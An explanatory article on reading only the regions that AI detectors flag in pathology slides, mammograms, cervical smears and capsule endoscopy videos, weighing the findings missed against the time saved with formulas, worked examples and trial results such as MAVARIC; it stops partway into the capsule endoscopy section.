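# Reading only the AI-flagged regions of a medical image: missed findings and time saved

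## What reading only the flagged regions saves and what it can miss

Clinicians search many medical images for signs of disease. A pathologist moves across a tissue slide looking for tumour cells, and a radiologist scrolls through a CT scan looking for nodules. Most of what they look at is normal, and the search can take much of their time. Computer-aided detection software does part of this search by marking the places that look suspicious. Researchers were testing it on breast X-rays by the late 1990s, and current systems mostly use neural networks.

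Take a lymph node that a surgeon removed along with a colon tumour. The pathologist has to decide whether the cancer has reached it, and the only evidence may be one deposit of tumour cells half a millimetre across. The scanned slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, which is over a thousand screenfuls at full magnification. The deposit fits inside one of them. Now suppose that a detector has already gone over the slide and marked six places to look. Linköping University (2022) described a tool of this kind: the pathologist sees an overview of the tissue and several areas that the AI has picked out, and if none of them holds tumour, the sample counts as clear. (The pathologist can also ignore the suggestions and examine everything.)

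Checking six flagged regions is much quicker than searching a whole slide. But a pathologist who checks only those regions will report a healthy node if the deposit lies outside them. Searching the rest of the slide guards against that, but uses up most of the time the detector saved.

### Terms

Pathologists, radiologists and engineers often have different names for the same thing.

- A *finding* is an abnormality that the reader should detect, such as a tumour deposit, a nodule or an abnormal cell. The *reader* is the clinician or trained technician who examines the image.
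- A *flagged region* is a part of an image (a field, tile, video frame or marked spot) that the AI selects as suspicious. A *false flag* is a flagged region that holds no true finding.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true findings that the detector flags when it works alone.
- *Recall* is the share of true findings that the whole process, reader plus AI, ends up detecting. Breast-screening papers use the same word for inviting a woman back for further tests; the term for that here is *call-back*.
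- *Prevalence* is the share of images, or of patients, that contain a finding.
- In *flagged-only reading* the reader examines the flagged regions and nothing else.
- In *full reading with marks*, also called concurrent reading, the reader searches the whole image with the AI's marks visible from the start.
- In *second-look reading*, or second-reader mode, the reader searches the whole image unaided and sees the marks afterwards.
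- In *pre-screening* the AI decides which whole exams a human reads at all.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, including its silence, in place of one's own examination.

### How many findings each way of reading detects

Follow a batch of findings through flagged-only reading. The detector flags a share s of them, its sensitivity. The reader looks at each flag and recognises a share f of the real ones, taking the others for false flags. So:

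recall of flagged-only reading = s × f

Since f is at most 1, recall can never exceed s. However good the reader is, a deposit outside the flags stays undetected.

Tsuruyama (2026), in *A Comparison of Whole Slide Image Analysis and Diagnostic Field Selection*, arrived at the same product with the roles reversed, so that a pathologist picks the fields of a slide and an AI analyses them. Overall sensitivity is the chance that the chosen fields contain the target (coverage) times the chance of detecting it if they do (conditional sensitivity), so it cannot exceed coverage. When the AI picks the fields and the human analyses them, coverage becomes s and conditional sensitivity becomes f.

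Now let the reader search the whole image with the marks in view. The flagged findings come through as before. Of the remaining share, 1 − s, the reader detects some fraction u in the course of the search:

recall of full reading with marks = s × f + (1 − s) × u

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote this equation for breast X-rays in terms of misses instead of detections. As reliability engineers, they treated the radiologist and the software as two components of one system. They concluded that improving the software helps only up to a point, because even if it marked every cancer, readers would still dismiss some of the marked ones.

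The formula for second-look reading is roughly the same, except that the reader finishes searching before any mark appears, so the marks can't affect u. Strigini and colleagues thought this order better protected the reader's own judgement, but doubted that readers would stick to it, since looking at the films and the marks together is faster.

Flagged-only reading finds more cancers than reading without AI, which has recall h, only when s × f is greater than h. This can happen because radiologists miss some cancers by not looking at them and others by not recognizing them. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss to incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. A flag on the cancer prevents this kind of miss, so f is usually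 higher than h. A flag helps less when the radiologist looks at the cancer and mistakes it for normal tissue.

### How long each way takes

Let n be the number of flags per image, t the seconds needed to check one, and T the time for a full search.

flagged-only time = n × t

full reading with marks = between T and T + n × t

The lower figure applies if the reader checks the marks during the search, and the upper figure applies if checking them adds time to the search. A reader who searches faster because the marks are there can take less time than T, as some have in trials, but this may worsen u.

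T also varies from image to image. When the task is only to decide whether any cancer is present, the pathologist can stop at the first deposit, so normal samples take longest. *Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (2020) makes this point about tumour detection generally. The same is true when reading only flagged regions, because the reader must dismiss every flag before calling an image clear. Where most images are normal, most of the time saved is therefore on normal images.

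This example uses made-up but plausible numbers. There are 1,000 findings, s is 0.92, f is 0.95 and h is 0.85. A full search of an image takes 180 seconds. The detector flags six regions per image, and each takes five seconds to read.

| Way of reading | Findings detected, out of 1,000 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 850 | 180 |
| Flagged-only | 874 | 30 |
| Full reading with marks, u = 0.85 | 942 | 180 to 210 |
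| Full reading with marks, u = 0.50 | 914 | 180 to 210 |
| Full reading with marks, u = 0.20 | 890 | 180 to 210 |

Flagged-only reading loses 126 findings, 80 that the detector never flagged and 46 that the reader dismissed. It still finds 24 more than the unaided reader, in a sixth of the time. But if the detector's sensitivity falls only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.89, flagged-only reading finds 846, fewer than the unaided reader. Such drops do happen. Linköping University listed small changes that can disrupt a detector for tissue slides, including a new dye supplier, thicker cuts and dust on the scanner's glass.

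Full reading with marks finds more in every row, but the time needed for each extra finding depends heavily on prevalence. In the middle row, searching the unflagged area adds 40 findings and takes at least 150 seconds per image. If one image in five holds a finding, the 1,000 findings are spread over 5,000 images, and the extra searching takes at least 208 hours, or about five hours per additional finding. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America. At four per 1,000, the 1,000 findings are spread over 250,000 images, and each additional finding takes about 260 hours. Reading a mammogram takes less than three minutes, so this figure illustrates the effect of low prevalence and is not an estimate for breast screening. Two departments with the same detector and equally good readers could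 reasonably make opposite choices if their prevalence differs.

### Searching part of the rest

There are options in between. Suppose that the reader checks all the flags and then searches a share c of the unflagged area:

recall = s × f + c × (1 − s) × u

time = n × t + c × T

With u at 0.50, searching a random quarter of the unflagged area brings the total to 884 findings in 75 seconds, and each further quarter adds ten findings and 45 seconds. That is a small gain for the time. Detectors generally give every region a score, so the reader can do better by starting with the regions that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If the top-scoring quarter of the unflagged area held 60% of the findings the detector missed, the reader would reach 898 findings in the same 75 seconds.

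Tsuruyama worked out when this sort of ranking helps. The model is a grid of 49 points, one of which is a lesion. A close look at a point uses one unit of the search budget and always reveals a lesion if there is one. One strategy uses the whole budget on close looks in no particular order. The other first takes a coarse look at all 49 points, which uses 2.45 units in total, and then uses the rest on close looks at the points with the highest scores.

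With a budget of 15 units, the unselective strategy detects the lesion 31% of the time and the selective one 42%. The selective strategy does better even though the coarse look is weak, with the lesion's score averaging only half a standard deviation above a normal point's, so that many normal points outrank it. It detects the lesion more often at every budget from 5 to 47 units. Below 5, the coarse look uses too much of the budget, and above 47, there is enough to look closely at nearly everything. If the lesion's score averages only a fifth of a standard deviation higher, the range shrinks to 14 to 38 units, and if the coarse look carries no information, the selective strategy is never better.

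An AI detector's overview takes none of the reader's time, so the disadvantage at very small time budgets disappears. A reader with time to examine the whole image still gains nothing by stopping early. Tsuruyama also concluded that broad coverage matters most in a search for a small lymph-node deposit, because nobody knows in advance where the deposit is and missing it has serious consequences.

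### What the detector misses, readers tend to miss too

The least certain number in the formulas is u. It is tempting to borrow h for it: if unaided readers find 85% of all findings, surely they find about 85% of those that the detector left out. That gives the 942 in the table. But it assumes that the detector's misses are a random sample of findings, and they aren't. A faint or tiny lesion is hard for software and hard for people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on auditing the errors that clinicians and AI share, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026)

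 gives screening mammography as its example: lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI as well.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested whether readers tend to miss the same cancers as the detector. They showed films of 30 cancers, 20 of which an early commercial detector had missed, to 19 readers who had no computer support. The readers called back 90% of the cancers that the tool had marked correctly, 66% of those where it had marked only the wrong place, and 46% of those it had left unmarked. Because these readers saw no marks, the difference lies in the cancers themselves. Leaving out six cancers that were probably invisible on film raises the last figure to 54%, still far below 90%. A separate group read the same films with the tool's output and called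 back only 21% of the unmarked cancers, so readers can miss even more of these cancers when they see the tool's marks.

A newer study gives values for the whole formula. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had radiologists review mammograms that already carried a first reader's marks. Across the repeated readings, the first reader had marked 316 of 368 chances to detect a cancer, and the second reader kept 303 of those marks. Of the 52 that the first reader had missed, the second reader found 20. In the terms above, s is 0.86, f is 0.96 and u is 0.38. Reading only the marked regions would have given a recall of 82%, and searching the whole mammogram raised it to 88%. These figures pool readings where the first reader was the AI with readings where it was a colleague, so they are only a rough guide to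 a detector's marks. All 13 of the correct marks that second readers rejected had come from the AI.

Strigini and colleagues express the overlap as a single term, the covariance between the detector's misses and the unaided reader's. If misses were independent in the worked example, both would miss 0.08 × 0.15 of the findings, or 12 in 1,000. If unaided readers find only half of what the detector leaves out, both miss 40 in 1,000. The difference, 28 in 1,000, is the covariance. But the overlap isn't complete. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* covers 26 breast cancers on which the AI and the human readers disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those the humans missed.

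Overlap also affects which detector improvements are worth making. Strigini and colleagues gave an illustration in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult. The detector misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the detector marks them and 18% when it doesn't; for difficult cancers the figures are 40% and 90%. Full reading then has a recall of 81.1%. Cutting the detector's misses tenfold on easy cancers raises recall only to 81.3%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cancers raises it to 82.9%.

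The order reverses when radiologists read only the flagged regions. With the same numbers, flagged-only reading starts at 75.5%. The tenfold cut on easy cancers raises this to 80.4%, and the cut on difficult ones raises it to 77.7%. A detector tuned to catch what radiologists overlook may therefore work well alongside full reading but poorly for flagged-only reading, where it also has to catch the ordinary cancers.

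### Rare findings

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested it in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The two conditions also differed in setting, which the researchers acknowledged they couldn't avoid.

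Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, observers' ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, but they required more evidence before reporting a target. This shift was larger in experiments that told observers after every trial whether they had been right. Clinics seldom do this, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

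Flagging may not prevent this. With four findings per 1,000 images and six flags on each image, about one flag in 1,630 marks a real finding. A reader who has dismissed hundreds of flags in a row may well dismiss the real one, which would make f lower in the clinic than in the trial that measured it. The unaided recall h also falls at low prevalence, so a fair comparison has to use values of f and h from the same prevalence. The flagged-only recall of 0.874 from the worked example is well above the unaided recall of 0.70 that Evans and colleagues found in the clinic, but slightly below the 0.88 they found in the laboratory.

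### One finding or several

The formulas count findings, but many decisions are made per patient. Doctors offer a colon cancer patient further treatment if any lymph node contains tumour, so detecting one deposit of three is enough for that decision. If reading only the flagged regions detects 87.4% of findings and misses are independent, the chance of detecting at least one is 87.4% for a patient with one finding, 98.4% with two and 99.8% with three.

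Assuming that the detector misses each deposit independently is again optimistic. Poor staining can hide all three deposits at once, and if the detector always found or missed all three together, the figure would be 87.4% however many there were. Patients with a single small deposit are most at risk, and a trial with many advanced cases can have excellent per-patient results that reveal little about them. When the doctor needs to know the number or extent of the findings, the per-finding figure is more relevant. Tsuruyama's grid shows how much the two can differ. With a budget of 30, the unselective strategy touches some part of a four-point lesion 98% of the time but covers all of it 13% of the time.

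Per-patient figures can mislead in another way, by giving credit for a flag in the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* deals with 46 cancers that came to light between screening rounds, after a normal result. The AI had marked the correct site in 16 of the earlier exams and a wrong one in 11. Counting exams, it had raised an alarm in 59%. Someone reading only the flagged spots would have had a chance at 35%. (These were hard cases by construction, and on review radiologists judged that 19 of the exams had shown no sign of cancer.)

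### Setting the threshold

A detector scores each region and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises s, but it also flags more normal regions, which raises n. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* measures this trade-off for breast screening. It covers seven studies with 447,676 exams, and its pooled figures are for Transpara, a commercial system that scores whole mammograms from 1 to 10. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 cut false positives from 72% to 11% and raised false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%. These thresholds apply to whole exams, but flagging regions within an image involves the same trade-off.

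In the worked example, suppose a lower threshold raises s from 0.92 to 0.96 and triples the flags to 18. Flagged-only reading then finds 912 of the 1,000 in 90 seconds, nearly as many as full reading with marks at u = 0.50, in half the time. This assumes that f stays at 0.95 even though the reader checks three times as many flags, nearly all of them false. If f drops to 0.90, the reader finds 864, ten fewer than with the original six flags, and takes three times as long. The lower threshold finds more only if f stays above 0.91.

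## Cervical smears: reading only the fields a machine selects

Flagged-only reading was first used on a large scale in cervical screening. A nurse or doctor brushes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory spreads them on a glass slide and stains them. A cytologist (a "cytoscreener" in British laboratories) then searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could develop into cancer. A slide holds tens of thousands of cells, of which perhaps only a handful are abnormal, and most slides have no abnormal cells. In England in 2008–09, 6.7% of the women screened had an abnormal result.

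### Twenty-two fields or ten

Most of the literature concerns two machines. US regulators approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint GS Imaging System in 2008. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a British trial of both and describes how each works.

The ThinPrep imager scans the slide, picks out 22 fields of view (the circles of glass visible through the microscope) and stores their positions. A motorised microscope then shows the screener each one in turn. If all 22 look normal, the screener signs the slide out as negative. If any look abnormal, the screener has to search the whole slide.

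FocalPoint shows ten fields and applies the same rule, but it also scores the slides themselves. It labels the lowest-scoring quarter or so "No Further Review", and a laboratory may file these as negative without anyone looking at them. It sorts the rest into five groups by how likely they are to be abnormal. FocalPoint therefore combines pre-screening of whole slides with flagged-only reading of the rest. ThinPrep doesn't score slides, so a screener looks at some part of every slide.

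### One abnormal field triggers a full reading

The escalation rule helps prevent under-grading. One field may show a mildly abnormal cell while severely abnormal cells lie elsewhere on the slide, and treatment depends on the worst cells. In the British trial, women with a high-grade result went straight to a clinic examination, while those with a low-grade result were first tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers. Stopping at the first abnormal field would have delayed the clinic examination for some women. Searching the whole slide also lets the screener clear a false alarm.

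The rule can't help a woman whose abnormal cells all lie outside the chosen fields, because the screener sees 22 normal fields and signs the slide out. It also can't help when a field contains an abnormal cell but the screener takes it for normal. If each abnormal slide counts as one finding, then s is the share of abnormal slides with at least one abnormal cell in the chosen fields, and f is the share of those on which the screener notices one. Recall is still s × f, because a full search begins only after the screener has noticed something.

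A laboratory is unlikely to learn of these losses unless it rechecks its negative slides. FocalPoint provides a partial safeguard by selecting at least 15% of the negative slides for quality-control review.

Escalation also takes time, and the American workload rules put a figure on it. A US cytologist may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. For machine-assisted slides, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services tell laboratories to count half a slide when the cytologist looks only at the chosen fields, one slide for a full reading, and one and a half when the cytologist does both. An escalated slide therefore uses three times as much of the daily allowance as one signed out from its fields. If e is the share of slides escalated:

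maximum slides per day = 100 / (0.5 + e)

With no escalations, the limit would be 200 slides. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, studied a large American laboratory where about 10% of slides are abnormal. If the laboratory escalates 10% of its slides, the limit is 167, and the escalated slides use a quarter of the allowance. The real escalation rate is probably higher, since some escalated slides turn out to be normal. At 50%, the limit is back at 100 and reading only the selected fields first saves nothing.

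### The MAVARIC trial

Kitchener and colleagues collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between March 2006 and February 2009, and kept 72,837 in the study. They randomly assigned 24,566 to manual reading only and 48,271 to paired reading, in which a screener first read the slide with one of the two imagers. The slide then went back among the routine ones with no marks on the glass, and a screener (almost always a different one) read it by hand. They included the manual-only group mainly so that the second screener couldn't tell which slides had already been through an imager.

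The worse of the two results determined each woman's next step. Women with a high-grade result, or with a low-grade result and a positive HPV test, went for colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and takes a biopsy if necessary. The endpoint was CIN2+, meaning cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) of grade 2 or worse, including cancer. CIN is a precancer that pathologists grade from 1 to 3, and the National Health Service treats it from grade 2.

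Doctors found 707 CIN2+ lesions in the paired group. The table shows which reading would have sent the woman to colposcopy.

| | Manual reading positive | Manual reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted reading positive | 577 | 31 |
| Machine-assisted reading negative | 83 | 16 |

Machine-assisted reading detected 608 of these lesions and manual reading 660, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For lesions of grade 3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95. The trial could measure only relative sensitivity because women with two negative readings seldom had a colposcopy, so nobody knows how many of them had a lesion. If manual reading detects 79% of lesions, a figure from earlier research, machine-assisted reading detects 6.3 percentage points fewer. Before the trial, the researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

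Machine-assisted reading raised slightly fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against 96.8% for manual reading. The researchers estimated that manual reading required 250 more colposcopies to detect 47 more lesions. They considered one more lesion for about every five extra colposcopies worthwhile.

The machine-assisted reading in this trial was also more thorough than reading only the flagged fields. In both groups, a second screener skimmed the whole of each negative slide for about a minute and a half, as the British programme normally requires. The 8% loss therefore occurred even with this extra check.

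When researchers timed the screeners, the first reading took 5.4 minutes by hand and 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with an imager. The gain over a whole working day was smaller because the skim, the paperwork and the breaks took about as long as before. Screeners read 40 to 42 slides a day by hand, 66 with the ThinPrep imager and 75 with FocalPoint, a gain of 60 to 80% according to the report.

Machine-assisted and manual reading cost about the same overall. Staff time per slide cost about £1.20 to £1.30 with an imager and £2.40 by hand, but preparing the slide cost £3.85 with an imager and £2.97 without one. Including clinic and treatment costs, each CIN2+ lesion detected cost £2,892 with machine assistance and £2,838 with manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing the imagers. The case for them would be stronger in a laboratory that can't hire enough screeners, since the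 cost comparison assumes that a laboratory can always buy more screener time.

### Misses inside the fields and outside them

Two pathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator investigated whether the machine or the screener had missed the lesions that only manual reading had detected. They could re-examine the machine-selected fields for 61 of the 83 lesions. The fields contained the abnormal cells in 46 cases but not in the other 15, six of which were FocalPoint slides in the "No Further Review" group.

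These numbers allow a rough estimate of s and f. If the split among the 61 holds for all 83, the machines failed to show about 20 lesions and the screeners failed to recognise about 63. Leaving out the 16 lesions that neither reading detected, there were 691:

s = 671 / 691 = 0.97

f = 608 / 671 = 0.91

On the same basis, manual reading detected 660 of 691 lesions, or 0.96. Even if the machines had chosen the fields perfectly (s = 1) and f had stayed the same, machine-assisted reading would have detected 626 lesions, 34 fewer than manual reading.

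The estimate has weaknesses. Every slide in the re-examination came from a woman with a lesion, so the reviewers may have been more likely to call a cell abnormal than a screener would be during routine work. That would make the estimate of s too high and that of f too low. The trial also used the manual result for the 3.6% of slides that the imagers failed to process, which makes the two readings look slightly more alike than they were.

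Even so, f is surprisingly low. It is usually higher than an unaided reader's recall, but in Manchester it was lower. One likely reason is that an abnormal slide usually has several abnormal cells, so someone who searches the whole slide has many chances to notice one, while the fields may include only a few of them. Kitchener and colleagues cite an Australian comparison by Halford and colleagues, in which the fields contained abnormal cells for 31 of the 37 lesions missed with the imager. In most of those 31, the cells appeared in only five of the 22 fields.

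The way the machine presents the fields may matter too. The Manchester reviewers looked for the cause of 39 of the screeners' misses. In nine, the fields had very few cells, and in seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. In manual screening the fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one is nearer the middle of the next, but the imagers move between separate fields. Six misses involved dense, dark clumps of cells, which are hard to judge without the surrounding tissue pattern for comparison. The reviewers found no explanation for another nine.

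Boredom is another possible cause. All five screeners who used the imagers said the work was more monotonous than manual screening, and four of them preferred reading by hand. Lack of practice is less likely, because the disagreements between the two readings were spread evenly over the three years.

### Slides that nobody reads

Using the FocalPoint ranking to skip slides missed fewer lesions than reading only the selected fields. The ranking placed 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) in the "No Further Review" group, which contained ten of the 321 CIN2+ lesions (3.1%). Among routine screening samples, which exclude women already under follow-up for an earlier abnormality, the group contained two of 222 lesions (0.9%). A laboratory could therefore have skipped more than a fifth of its routine slides and missed under 1% of the lesions, compared with 8% when reading only the selected fields.

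Skimming the "No Further Review" slides added little here. Screeners marked 26 of them as something other than negative, and none of those women turned out to have anything worse than CIN1.

Manual reading found the ten lesions, so these figures leave out any lesion that the screener also missed. Follow-up is a better test. Kitchener and colleagues describe an Italian study by Troni and colleagues of 30,658 women who returned for their next screening. Some had first had a machine-assisted reading on an earlier version of FocalPoint, and others a manual reading. The second round detected similar numbers of CIN2+ lesions in the two groups.

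Leaving more slides unread works less well. The next-lowest fifth of the ranked slides held 18 lesions, and so did the fifth above it. Leaving both fifths unread would save more money, but the trial's economists found this would not be worthwhile if the health service is willing to pay £2,500 for each extra lesion detected. The top-ranked fifth held 205 of the 321 lesions. Screeners still spent about the same time on slides in every group, between 3.2 and 3.4 minutes of total staff time per slide, though they could have slowed down for those most likely to be abnormal.

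### Studies that favoured the imagers

Most comparisons published before MAVARIC favoured the machines. Kitchener and colleagues list about 20 of them, and differences in design explain much of the disagreement.

Several studies compared one period with another. Pacheco and colleagues found that the share of slides with a high-grade result rose from 0.46% to 0.78% after a laboratory adopted the ThinPrep imager. But other things can change between two periods, and a higher rate of abnormal results does not necessarily mean that more precancer was detected. Lozano's before-and-after study provides stronger evidence. High-grade results rose by 38%, and biopsies confirmed about the same proportion of them as before (83% against 84%), so at least some of the additional results were probably real lesions.

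Davey and colleagues split 55,164 samples, preparing one half of each as a conventional smear read by hand and the other as a liquid-based slide read with the imager. Reading with the imager detected 1.29 more cases of confirmed high-grade disease per 1,000 women. However, blood and mucus can hide cells on a conventional smear, and liquid-based slides have a cleaner, thinner layer, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the imager and how much from the slide preparation.

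In a third group of studies, cytologists read the same slides with and without the machine, but a panel of cytologists decided which slides were truly abnormal. In a study sponsored by the ThinPrep manufacturer, Biscotti and colleagues found a sensitivity for high-grade slides of 79.9% with the imager and 74.1% by hand. For FocalPoint, Wilbur and colleagues reported 85.3% with the machine and 65.7% by hand. A panel can only confirm what is visible on the slide. Without a biopsy, it cannot determine which abnormal-looking cells came from a lesion that needs treatment.

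The study by Roberts and colleagues was the closest in design to MAVARIC. They read the same liquid-based slides by hand and with the ThinPrep imager, and checked the results against biopsies. Sensitivity for high-grade disease was 81.1% with the imager, which missed 14 cases, and 86.8% with manual reading, which missed nine. The numbers are small, but manual reading was also more sensitive in MAVARIC.

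A Scottish evaluation randomly assigned around 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep-assisted reading and found similar rates of high-grade results, 1.38% with manual reading and 1.45% with assisted reading. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies. But nobody read a slide both ways, and the endpoint was again the cytologist's grade. Only about one slide in 70 was high-grade, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss of lesions.

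The comparison also depends on the unaided reader's skill, and flagged-only reading looks best against a weak reader. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, had one inexperienced trainee doctor read 1,500 slides by hand and then again from the 22 fields. The trainee detected 35 of 56 abnormal slides by hand (62.5%) and 45 with the imager (80%), and worked about a third faster with it. False positives rose from 0.4% to 1.3%. The reference standard was an experienced consultant's reading, so the study provides little evidence about precancer. It does suggest that the imager can help a beginner, whereas the Manchester service had experienced staff and a second look at every negative slide.

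In Özcan and colleagues' study, the imager initially rejected about 300 slides, mostly because of air bubbles, and about 70 were still unreadable after cleaning and new cover slips. A laboratory has to read such slides by hand.

### Galleries of cells

Newer systems do not use a microscope. The Genius Digital Diagnostics System, also from Hologic, photographs the slide at several depths and merges the sharpest parts into one image. A neural network then examines all the cells and displays the most relevant ones in a gallery. US regulators cleared the system in 2024. The cytologist can reach a diagnosis from the gallery, so an abnormal image does not automatically lead to a full reading, and the extra time that step takes is largely saved.

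Murphy and colleagues compared it with the ThinPrep imager on 1,500 consecutive cases. Two pairs, each made up of a cytologist and a pathologist, read the cases with both systems, leaving at least two weeks between readings. Average time per case, including the pathologist's, fell from 138 seconds to 70. Staff also spent about one hour a day carrying slides, down from more than five.

Accuracy is harder to judge. The study compared readers' results with the laboratory's original diagnoses, which were abnormal for 87 of the 1,500 cases. Readers agreed with 74 of those 87 diagnoses when using Genius and 66 when using the older imager, a difference that chance could explain. On normal slides, agreement was lower with Genius (92.0% against 96.1%), and readers using it called more of all cases abnormal (10.0% against 6.3%). Pathologists therefore had to review more cases, although total reading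 time was still about half.

The comparison may be unfair to Genius. The laboratory normally works with the ThinPrep imager, so a lesion that the imager's fields missed but the Genius gallery showed would have counted as a false alarm. Murphy and colleagues had no biopsy results to check such cases. Only six cases were high-grade or possibly high-grade, too few to show whether Genius misses serious disease. Two of the authors work for Hologic.

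Readers were faster still with AICyte, a Chinese system that shows 20 images per slide. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 485 slides, 185 of which had atypical glandular cells. These cells appear in no more than 1% of smears, but they can be a sign of cancer of the cervix or the womb lining, and HPV tests don't detect womb lining cancer. An experienced pathologist took 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 seconds with the 20 images.

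Three pathologists read the images, and their majority view was that 15 of the 185 glandular slides were negative. Where those women had biopsies, none showed anything worse than CIN1, so by the study's measure no serious lesion was missed. However, a majority of three is a more forgiving test than a single reader. Individually, the pathologists called 201, 212 and 238 of all the slides negative, a wide range for people looking at identical images, against 200 in the original reports. The slides were also a selected set, and the system's developer took part in the study.

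Selecting suspicious cells now seems close to solved, at least on slides like those that developers have tested. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning*, had a neural network pick the ten most suspicious cells on each of 447 abnormal slides. By majority vote of three pathologists, every slide had at least one truly abnormal cell among its ten, so s was 1.00 on this set. The pathologists agreed less about individual cells. One judged 96.8% of the picks to be abnormal, another 88.0% and the third 80.6%. They were looking at the same small pictures, which suggests that f varies a good deal between readers.

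The largest test of this kind of system comes from a screening programme in the Chinese province of Hubei, which screened about 700,000 women. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) evaluates the programme's software, which scores each slide and displays its 20 most suspicious patches. Technicians graded the slides that the AI flagged as abnormal and skimmed the rest. For comparison, cytologists manually read all the abnormal slides and a random tenth of the normal ones. AI-assisted reading was 5.8 percentage points more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading.

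That design favours the AI, because a lesion that the AI missed could be found only if its slide was in the random tenth. One such lesion was found, and counting it ten times, to account for the nine-tenths that no cytologist read in full, shrinks the AI's advantage to about five points. This correction depends on a single case, so the true figure could be quite different. The study also counted a woman as healthy if her slide looked normal in both readings, and the company that makes the software ran the laboratory. Still, the result is the opposite of MAVARIC's. The AI's lead came mostly from grading. Both readings found something abnormal on nearly all of the slides with CIN2+, but the cytologists more often gave it the lowest abnormal grade, which the study did not count as a detection.

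Reading only selected cells may become less valuable as more countries test for HPV first and have cytologists read only the slides of women who test positive. Cheng and colleagues tried their system on 395 such women, of whom 169 (43%) had abnormal slides. Its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 82%, compared with 95% and 94% in the general screening sample. The system had no special training for these slides, which often also show bacterial infections, so retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy. The workload savings could also be small. If a laboratory using the ThinPrep imager sent 43% of its slides for full reading, the American limit would be about 107 slides a day, hardly more than the 100 allowed when every slide is read in full.

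## Capsule endoscopy: watching only the frames the AI selects

Flagged-only reading has spread from slides to video. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which photographs the small bowel several times a second as the gut moves it along. Doctors use capsule endoscopy mainly to find the cause of bleeding or anaemia when examinations of the stomach and colon have not, and also to look for Crohn's disease. A recording typically lasts about eight hours and contains some 50,000 frames.

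Under European guidance, a gastroenterologist watches the small-bowel part of the video at no more than ten frames a second. Angioectasias, small clusters of fragile, dilated blood vessels, are a common cause of bleeding. Nobody can steer the capsule back for another look, and if it drifts past one quickly, the lesion may appear in only three frames, or about a third of a second in a video that can take half an hour or more to watch.

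### What readers miss without AI

Conventional readers miss many lesions. In *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), three professors listed 860 lesions in 20 recordings. Four experienced readers using ordinary software recorded 34% of them on average, and four trainees recorded 25%. One patient with Crohn's disease had 172 of the lesions, so many were probably minor, and the figures probably exaggerate how often readers miss something that matters.

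A better guide is how often readers miss the explanation for a patient's symptoms. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026) had two very experienced readers who knew each patient's full history examine 242 recordings, and they found an explanation in 128 patients. Experienced readers without AI or the history missed it in 14.8% of those patients.

Readers miss lesions partly because they tire. Beg and colleagues found that lesion detection fell by up to 20% after a reader had gone through a single recording. Training may not help much, since Rondonotti and colleagues found no significant improvement after a dedicated programme. The unaided recall h is therefore low in capsule endoscopy, which favours reading only the flagged frames.

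### Watching only the selected frames

The main prospective test of flagged-only reading is *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024), which covered 133 patients at 14 European centres. A gastroenterologist at the patient's own hospital first read the whole video in the usual way. A second reader at another centre then watched only the frames in which ProScan, a neural network built into the capsule's software, had marked an abnormality. The second reader didn't know the first reader's results. A board of experts compared the two readings.

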